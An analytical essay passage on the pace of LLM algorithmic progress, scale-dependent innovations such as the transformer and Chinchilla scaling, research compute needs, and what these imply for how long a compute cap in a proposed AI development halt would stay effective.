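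*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author disclaims expertise, is more sceptical. It estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It tests this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73. The essay roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), better use of the hardware (2.5) and better data (8).

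Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they cut it by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year. That is close to the low case of 1.6 used earlier to calculate how long a compute limit would last. The breakdown is guesswork and the example is a small model, so it is weak evidence about the frontier. But it does show that costs can fall a lot while algorithms improve fairly slowly.

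Distillation can also make progress look faster, but it is unclear how much it affects the published figures. Ho and colleagues estimated 6-fold progress a year when they excluded models they believed to be distilled, and 5-fold when they included them. This suggests that distillation doesn't explain their result. But companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so some of the models left in the sample may have been distilled from a larger one.

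### Which rate a halt should use

Governments planning a halt would have two questions about efficiency. The first is how soon a small developer could reproduce an existing model. This depends on catch-up progress, the fall in training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. The second is how soon someone could build a model more capable than any before it while staying within the limit. This depends on frontier progress, the contribution of better algorithms to new capabilities.

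Fitted lines measure only catch-up progress, because each line begins with a model that has already reached a given level of capability. Frontier progress is harder to measure directly, because nobody has used the methods of 2023 to train a model that matches the best model of 2025. The statistical studies have to use smaller models to infer how much compute that would have taken.

For capabilities that already exist, a planner should probably use a g of about 10 or 20. The MIRI draft uses 3, which now looks too low for this purpose, even by Scher's own later estimate. At g = 20, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the draft's limit after four or five months, rather than the year it would take at g = 3.

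Catch-up might slow during a halt, because some of it depends on distillation. Between 2023 and 2025, developers of small models kept getting better teacher models as the largest companies released new ones. A halt would end that supply, but the MIRI draft would let existing teachers stay in use, so the fast rates measured in recent years might continue for a while. Once small models had learnt most of what they could from those teachers, further progress would have to come from other sources.

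Distillation can't directly push the best models further, so 3 to 6 is a more reasonable central guess for new capabilities than 60, though Ho's 10 is possible. This is a problem for anyone designing a halt, because a halt is mainly meant to prevent systems that nobody has built yet, and researchers have the poorest measurements of the rate that matters most for those systems.

### Progress if compute stopped growing

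All of these estimates come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. In the data that Mertens and colleagues used, the best model at the end took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. Nobody has observed what happens to algorithmic progress when compute is frozen, and extrapolating the past rate assumes that a freeze would not change it.

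Algorithmic progress might slow considerably if compute for experiments stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecasting model treats that compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so in the long run the yearly rate of progress is proportional to the growth in compute. Under this model, if the growth stopped, algorithms would still improve, but at a rate that fell towards zero. They say they treated compute as the only input because this was plausible and simplified the mathematics, and they acknowledge that the assumption is open to dispute. Someone who thinks that researchers' ideas matter more than their experiments would expect a much smaller slowdown.

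Past algorithmic gains may also have depended on larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. In that case, capability would eventually level off if compute stopped growing. But a halt would give researchers a strong reason to turn to methods that work well in small training runs. The paper suggests they might do this if they faced a long-term limit on compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

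The historical record isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because compute and algorithms improved together throughout. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers vary either compute or the algorithm and hold everything else fixed.

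## Training experiments on algorithms and scale

Researchers have run some experiments of the kind Whitfill recommends, though mostly on tiny models. These are usually ablations, in which the researcher trains a model with and without some innovation, keeps everything else the same, and compares how much compute each version needs to reach a given prediction error, or loss. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain. Repeating this with models of several sizes produces two curves of loss against compute. For a compute limit, it matters a great deal whether the gap between those curves changes as compute grows.

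With a parallel shift, a gain measured in a small experiment also holds in a large one. If the slope changes, the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses. The table shows two hypothetical innovations that both halve the compute needed in a small training run. The second one's gain grows sixfold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

| FLOP used by the new method | FLOP the old method needs, parallel shift | FLOP the old method needs, changed slope |
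|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 (gain 2) | 2 × 10^16 (gain 2) |
| 10^18 | 2 × 10^18 (gain 2) | 1.2 × 10^19 (gain 12) |
| 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 (gain 2) | 7.2 × 10^21 (gain 72) |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 (gain 2) | 4.3 × 10^24 (gain 432) |

A researcher who tested both only at 10^16 FLOP would think them equally good. The second is a scale-dependent innovation. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation capability = k × log(F) + b to released models. In this equation, a parallel shift raises b and a steeper slope raises k. They assumed that all progress raised b and left changes in k for later work.

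The growing gain follows from the shape of scaling laws. Above some floor, loss falls as a power of compute, C^(−α). Setting the old method's loss equal to the new method's gives

gain ∝ C^(α_new / α_old − 1),

where C is the compute the new method uses. If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant. If they differ even slightly, the difference compounds over many powers of ten.

### From LSTMs to transformers

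In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 2024 observational estimate, which implied that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Innovation | What it changes | Gain |
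|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block, not after | Where the network rescales its signals | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | The rule for adjusting weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function each unit applies to its input | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | The formula for rescaling signals | 1.09 |
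| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of adjustments changes during training | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also reversed four of the changes at once to recreate something like the original transformer of 2017. They measured a 1.33-fold difference, although multiplying the separate results had predicted 3.55-fold. They suggest that the parts of a modern design suit one another, so removing one hurts more than adding it originally helped.

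The switch to the transformer brought a larger gain. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage at once. At about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer needed roughly a sixth of the compute an LSTM did. Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a 60-fold gain at that scale.

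They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew to about 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, but the modern transformer and the recreated 2017 version had nearly the same slope, as did the two rules for adjusting weights. In the paper's November 2026 revision, the exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With these exponents, the gain in the formula above grows as C^0.39, or about sixfold for every hundredfold increase in compute, like the invented example in the table.

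The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide a compute budget between network size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule that put too much of any extra compute into a bigger network. DeepMind's 2022 correction, Chinchilla scaling, increases both at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of training models to measure it. They found that it nearly disappears around the sizes the OpenAI team had tested and then grows, reaching 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure they use for the 2023 frontier.

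The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters and used 40 tokens per parameter, which is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula. They project the curves to 10^23 FLOP, about 500,000 times as much. Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over that distance, and the paper's sensitivity tests give totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer's exponent is close to the one in a similar earlier study, but there is little research on scaling LSTMs to compare with. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap or even change its slope. The transformer's gain with scale seems well supported within the range they tested, but the size of the gain at the frontier is much less certain.

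### The paper's different totals

People quote several totals from this research, and they answer different questions.

| Total gain over an LSTM | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 6,930-fold | First version of the paper, at the 2023 frontier |
| 3,360-fold | November 2026 revision, at the 2023 frontier |
| 21,400-fold | First version, at the larger frontier of 2025 |
| 155-fold | First version, with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP |

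The first two differ because of a new fit to the LSTM and transformer curves. The original calculation multiplied 725 for the switch to transformers by 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 for everything else. The revision lowers the first factor to 352, which reduces the total to about 3,400. Gundlach and colleagues still give 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain, and better data or many small innovations might account for the difference.

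In the revision, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide gains that multiply. The first version's figures, a 21,400-fold total and a 91% share, are for the same innovations in a larger training run.

The 155-fold figure is the most relevant to a halt. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, spreads it over 2017 to 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year. Spreading it over 2012 to 2023 gives 1.6-fold a year. Another passage of the paper gives only 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP, so even the small-scale total is rough.

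All these totals use the LSTM as their baseline, which can make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and changed nothing else until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time because training runs got bigger, a statistical study would attribute a tenfold improvement, or nearly 40% a year, to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary transformers.

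This would help explain why the observational studies found such smooth progress. Developers increased compute at a fairly steady rate, and the benefit of a single change in slope rose steadily as compute grew. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that a few scale-dependent changes might account for much of the measured gain, and that earlier research mostly overlooked this.

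### Progress on small models

A halt would begin with the transformer already in use, so the gains made since its introduction are a better guide to progress during a halt than its gains over the LSTM. The predicted gain from the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues measured is only about 2.85-fold in small models between 2019 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year.

Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, suggest a somewhat faster pace. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with up to 124 million active parameters, and try to reach a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. They document each record in enough detail to estimate the number of operations as well as the time. The records imply that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Nearly all the time saved since the competition began in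 2024 came from doing fewer operations, not from using the chips more efficiently.

That figure probably overstates algorithmic progress a little, because some winning tricks are specific to the competition and may not work in larger models. But the rules hold the dataset fixed, so the records leave out one of the main sources of progress. Roughly adjusting for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

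*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, directly tests the effect of data. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP of compute, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The oldest dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from a far larger scrape of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

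The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold product of the separate gains. The essay describes the effects of data and recipe as mostly independent, which is hard to reconcile with such a large shortfall, although the two calculations use different methods and the test scores are noisy.

These three results are all close to a rate of 1.6, but they count different things, so their agreement is probably a coincidence and doesn't confirm that rate. The 155-fold total includes the switch to transformers and excludes data, the speedrun excludes both, and the September study includes data but starts after the transformer. Together, the experiments make a rate between 1.3 and 2.2 plausible for pre-training small models, which is slower than the 3-fold rate in the MIRI draft.

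Gains from better data might also shrink in larger models. Choosing training text carefully helps small models a lot because they have little capacity, while a large model can absorb more mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites research in which filtering improved small training runs but became counterproductive with enough compute. Nobody has repeated the September experiment near 10^24 FLOP, so it isn't clear how much developers working at the MIRI draft's limit would gain from better data.

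### Innovations that depend on compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also separate compute-independent innovations, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which need a large training run to show their value. They estimated from published results that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture of experts a 7- to 11-fold gain. The compute-independent innovations they examined each reduced the required operations by less than a factor of two.

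They then tested five innovations on two small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps.

| Innovation | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
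| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues take the improvement in the last two rows as a sign of compute dependence. The evidence is thin because the experiments covered only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, and only two compute-dependent innovations, neither of which beat the baseline at either size. Multi-query attention is mainly meant to make a finished model faster to run, so a test of training efficiency mostly misses its benefit.

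Two results also cast doubt on the division between dependent and independent innovations. The combined gain from the supposedly independent innovations fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. In the larger model, both dependent innovations ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should have meant a gain of at least 1. The literature review is more useful than the experiment, although its top figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

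Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, because small models would still benefit from compute-independent innovations. They therefore want oversight to cover algorithmic research too. Their conclusion requires only that some gains survive at low compute, which every experiment described here supports, but it doesn't establish how quickly a hardware limit would fail.

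### The case for relying on a cap

Forethought draws nearly the opposite policy lesson from scale dependence. If most past gains appeared only because developers kept adding compute, then estimates such as 3-fold a year overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a hard cap. The cap would stay effective for longer, and the case for also banning research would be weaker. Forethought applies this argument to the MIRI draft's restrictions on research.

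If governments let training runs keep growing but try to slow algorithmic research, as the *AI 2040* proposal would, scale-dependent innovations would become more valuable and easier to spot. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers would need much less skill to notice that it was better. More compute might also let researchers use kinds of algorithm that don't work at all in smaller training runs.

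This could make a large difference to the first half of the argument. A tenfold safety margin that lasts about two years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year would last almost nine at 1.3-fold. Governments might reasonably prefer several more years of a cap that inspectors can check to a research ban that they may be unable to verify.

However, the slow rates come from models trained with 10^19 FLOP or less, and the MIRI cap is at 10^24. Forethought notes that the rate depends on where compute is held fixed. If developers had been able to use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP throughout the period from 2012 to 2023, then on the revised extrapolation the transformer would have delivered its 352-fold gain as soon as someone invented it. The total gain by 2023 would have been the same 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, so compared with this fixed budget, growing compute changed only when developers received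 the gains.

A high cap would still allow scale-dependent gains up to the cap and prevent only those above it. If algorithmic progress is 2.1-fold a year, a tenfold margin lasts about three years, compared with about two at 3-fold. That average is misleading, because most of the progress would have come in two jumps, in 2017 and 2022. Between jumps, a cap might last much longer than Forethought's critics would expect, but one new design as important as the transformer could use up a hundredfold margin at once.

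Any estimate of how likely that is rests on a very small sample. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post announcing the results of Gundlach and colleagues, asks what would happen after a third change of this kind if two produced 91% of the gains. The data fit both this possibility and another commenter's view that algorithmic progress would be slow without more compute.

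The mixture-of-experts design may already be a third change. It passes each token through only a few of the network's many specialised parts, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, and the gain was still growing in both. The LessWrong discussion includes an estimate of 3-fold to 6-fold, depending on how small a share of the network each token uses. Replacing the assumed 2 with 7 would raise the revised total from 3,360 to roughly 12,000.

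A larger gain from mixture of experts would strengthen Forethought's claim that most progress depends on scale, but it would also make such innovations look less rare, which would count against a cap. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes another candidate. Its main technique enlarges the network during training, and the gain increases with compute. A model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with about a twentieth of the compute. Some of that saving presumably comes from improvements in data since 2020. Still, that version of GPT-3 took around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the new model needed only about 10^21, a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft.

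### Post-training and existing models

Almost all this evidence concerns pre-training loss, while much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training. One important method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems such as maths questions and a program rewards it for correct answers. Forethought thinks the gain from this method probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. But nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute, and Forethought says some of its conclusions would be weaker if this guess were wrong.

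Even if the guess is right, it offers less protection than it appears to, because post-training needs a capable model to start from and the MIRI draft would still allow some further training of existing models. A developer could therefore apply a new post-training method to a model built before the cap and benefit from its scale without repeating the original training run. None of these experiments covers distillation from such models.

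Because of scale dependence, a covert cluster limited to small training runs would benefit less from a new idea than a large monitored one. With the exponents from the revised paper, the gain from an innovation like the transformer is only a sixth as large at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^24. This gives governments a reason to keep the permitted size of undeclared clusters low.

The second half of Forethought's argument seems stronger than the first. It requires only that some undiscovered innovations work better at scale, and recent research on mixture of experts and model growth suggests they do. Slowing research while compute grows would mean suppressing ideas that become steadily easier to find.

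Under a hard cap, a research restriction would be useful mainly for preventing the rare change that alters the slope, rather than every small efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a compute limit would itself make such changes harder to discover, because their benefits may look modest in small experiments. That was true of Chinchilla scaling, whose advantage appeared only in large training runs. The argument is less convincing for the transformer, which was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about two seconds.

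## How much computing AI research needs

A limit on chips might slow AI research even if no law restricted the research itself, because researchers test new algorithms by training models. How well this would work depends on how much compute a useful discovery takes and whether more or better researchers can make up for having fewer chips.

### The cost of past discoveries

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP of the original experiments by adding up the compute for every model in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations. He also estimated hardware capacity, the combined top speed of the chips. The table shows some examples, with hardware capacity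 converted to H100s at his rate of about 1,000 trillion operations a second per H100.

| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Compares all the tokens in a passage at once | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up that comparison | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's stored values across chips | Negligible | 50 |
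| Tensor parallelism | Splits the work within each layer across chips | 7.0 × 10^22 | 64 |
| Chinchilla scaling | Balances network size and data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| DeepSeekMoE | Improves the mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

The experiments that introduced the transformer took little computing. The transformer's inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together, the eight chips had less than a tenth of the top speed of a single H100. One H100 running at half its top speed could repeat all the experiments in under a day.

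Testing ZeRO took very few operations but a lot of hardware. When many chips train a model, each normally keeps its own copy of the weights and other values needed for training. ZeRO divides these values among the chips, so a larger model fits in memory. The arithmetic stays the same, so the inventors didn't need a full training run to check that a model still learnt properly. A few training steps were enough, but showing that the method worked on a large cluster took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on undeclared clusters would have ruled out that test, while a cap on total operations would not. Either rule would have allowed the transformer experiments.

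Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP, mostly for the same reason as ZeRO. For the others, the FLOP used in development grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76). The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so research teams must also have been spending more.

If these trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and, excluding the negligible cases, 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. Even so, the ban alone may not stop most research, because Barnett measured the compute researchers used, which may be well above what they needed. Teams with more hardware also used more FLOP, as one would expect if researchers run bigger experiments when they have the chips.

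### Which discoveries a cap would have stopped

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. A cap on operations might give each researcher or company a budget, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which one H100 running at half speed can do in about three and a half weeks. A hardware cap would limit the chips each could own and use. He found that capping operations at the compute used to train GPT-2, or hardware at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He also concluded that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

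The hardware result is less certain than the result for operations, because Barnett could estimate hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP. Since the missing estimates are mostly for the largest projects, the share of innovations that were possible on eight H100s may be lower than half.

However, most of the innovations that an eight-chip cap would have blocked would do little to undermine a halt. Nine of the 23 clearly exceed the cap, and eight of those do the same arithmetic faster or across more chips, as ZeRO does. They help a developer run a large cluster but don't reduce the number of operations a capability requires. The ninth is a method for training with 8-bit numbers.

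The operation counts in the catalogue suggest that the MIRI limits would not stop research by themselves. For 24 of the 36 innovations, the experiments total less than 10^22 FLOP per innovation, the level at which monitoring would begin, and all 36 totals are under 10^24. The draft applies these thresholds to single training runs, which are smaller than the totals. Sixteen H100s at half speed could perform all the operations behind Chinchilla scaling in about five months, and those behind multi-token prediction, which required the most compute, in about a year and a half.

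The compute needed to make a discovery also seems to have little to do with its importance. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling were the two big scale-dependent innovations in the training experiments described earlier, and Chinchilla scaling took about 2,600 times as much compute to develop. A strict cap on operations could have blocked the development of Chinchilla scaling but not the transformer.

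Barnett's totals leave out much of the compute that research uses. They cover only published experiments, so they exclude failed ideas, early exploration and the earlier work on which each innovation built. They usually exclude later tests on larger models too. They also omit innovations that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret, and those companies often work at the largest scales. Finally, they omit post-training, which used much less compute than pre-training when Barnett wrote. Experiments on it may therefore have needed less compute, but developers have been putting more compute into post-training since.

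However, the researchers in the catalogue were not trying very hard to save compute. Under a cap, researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, or run a few chips for longer. They might also turn to ideas that take little compute to test and suit small models, and these ideas would do the most to weaken a fixed limit on training. So although the totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, the discoveries may have required less.

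### Testing ideas on larger models

The need to test ideas on larger models is probably the best argument for relying on a chip limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a 2025 interview in which senior Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer said that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly. Researchers have to run larger experiments to find out which ideas are worth keeping. Without enough chips, they might still have plenty of ideas but be unable to tell which ones work at scale.

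Larger experiments are also easier for outsiders to notice, so someone who needs to confirm an idea on a much bigger model takes more risk. Scher thinks a cluster of eight H100s, which was enough for around half of Barnett's innovations, is small enough to be effectively undetectable.

How large an experiment needs to be depends on the size of the model the researcher eventually wants to train. A company preparing a run of 10^26 FLOP needs to know whether an idea still works at that scale. A covert project that can manage only 10^24 FLOP can run smaller tests, and it could still use a method that stops helping above that scale. A halt therefore makes large experiments harder to run and also reduces the need for them.

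Researchers can also sometimes use smaller models to predict the results of larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A thousandth of 10^24 FLOP is 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in a day or two. But predicting how a familiar method will scale is easier than predicting which of several new methods will still perform best in a larger model, and Dean and Shazeer's remark suggests that predicting this is still hard.

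### Compute and labour

How much a limit on chips would slow AI research depends on whether compute and researchers' labour are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other. Taking away the chips would then slow research a lot even if every researcher kept working, and a separate research ban might add little. If they are substitutes, a company could make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other, so neither a limit on chips nor a research ban would achieve much alone.

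Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They describe progress in algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is labour and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for effort wasted when many people work in parallel. F combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort:

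F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The value of σ makes an enormous difference to a halt. Suppose that compute and labour start with equal weight, that λ is 1, and that governments take away 99% of research compute while the researchers carry on. If algorithms had been improving 3-fold a year, the formula gives these initial rates:

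| σ | Research effort left | New yearly factor | How long a tenfold margin lasts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35% | 1.5 | 6 years |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 21 years |
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | About 200 years |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so a company that could easily replace people with compute should have shifted strongly towards compute. Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

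They also tried a "frontier experiments" model, because experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to the company's research compute divided by the training compute of its models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

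We can't tell from the data which model is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so that estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge.

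Even if the frontier-experiments model is right, it supports a chip limit less than it appears to. A company with 10^26 FLOP for research and models that take 10^26 FLOP to train can run one full-size experiment. If a halt cuts both figures to 10^24, the company can still run one. Chips would be a severe bottleneck for improving the old frontier models, but not necessarily for improving the smaller models that a halt allows.

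Barnett's growth rates also raise some doubt about whether compute for experiments must grow as fast as compute for the largest models. The compute used to develop published innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold, so published experiments were getting smaller relative to those models. But the largest companies may have been running much bigger experiments in private.

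Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI systems that can do all AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Many of their arguments also apply to a halt, which would hold hardware roughly fixed.

Eth and Davidson accept that past progress may have depended on growing hardware, but they list several ways around a shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. Researchers could check their designs more carefully before using any compute, or concentrate on prompting and fine-tuning, which need few large experiments. With enough labour, researchers might even turn to methods that rely less on training. They also mention that if useful experiments require increasingly capable models, the compute saved may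 go into larger experiments rather than more of them.

Their estimate depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Allowing for fixed hardware, they put r between roughly 0.5 and 2, so they can't say which would happen. Even if progress eventually slowed, they think that for a year or so software alone might improve AI about as fast as software, hardware and spending together do today. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in November 2025, argued that the whole debate relies on weaker data than most people realise and that resolving it will take experiments.

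### How much research AI agents already do

These estimates of σ assume that people did all the research, which was reasonable for the years before 2025 but no longer is. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of their own. Before June, total agent time had been less than total staff time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents at list prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000.

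OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to agents, because the company's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI says compute may become a more important constraint as others ease. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

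In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the agents' average success rate at 46% on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Some researchers were using $23,000 of agent computing a day.

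Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and Google's statements show how hard it is to tell whether it has. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some components of AI research while people remained involved, but it found no significant overall acceleration. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

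Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance may be keeping progress at its old pace. A company also has commercial reasons to promote its AI in an interview, while a safety assessment addresses a narrower question. I'd put more weight on the October finding when estimating the current rate, but it doesn't show what would happen if Google took the agents away.

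*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether better research can replace compute. In its eight AI research tasks, AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran all the experiments on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of the chip's time, or about 7 × 10^19 FLOP at half speed, which is less than twice the total for the transformer paper. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

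Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and about every 14 months before that. If the result carried over to real research, Opus 5.5 could complete an expert's year of experiments in a little over five months on the same chips. It might not match the expert over a full year with less than half the chips, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments that ran one after another.

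The models' final scores improved less dramatically, doubling about every 14.6 months relative to the human baseline, with no recent acceleration. Models were therefore reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of the results had not jumped to match. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much of AI research lacks.

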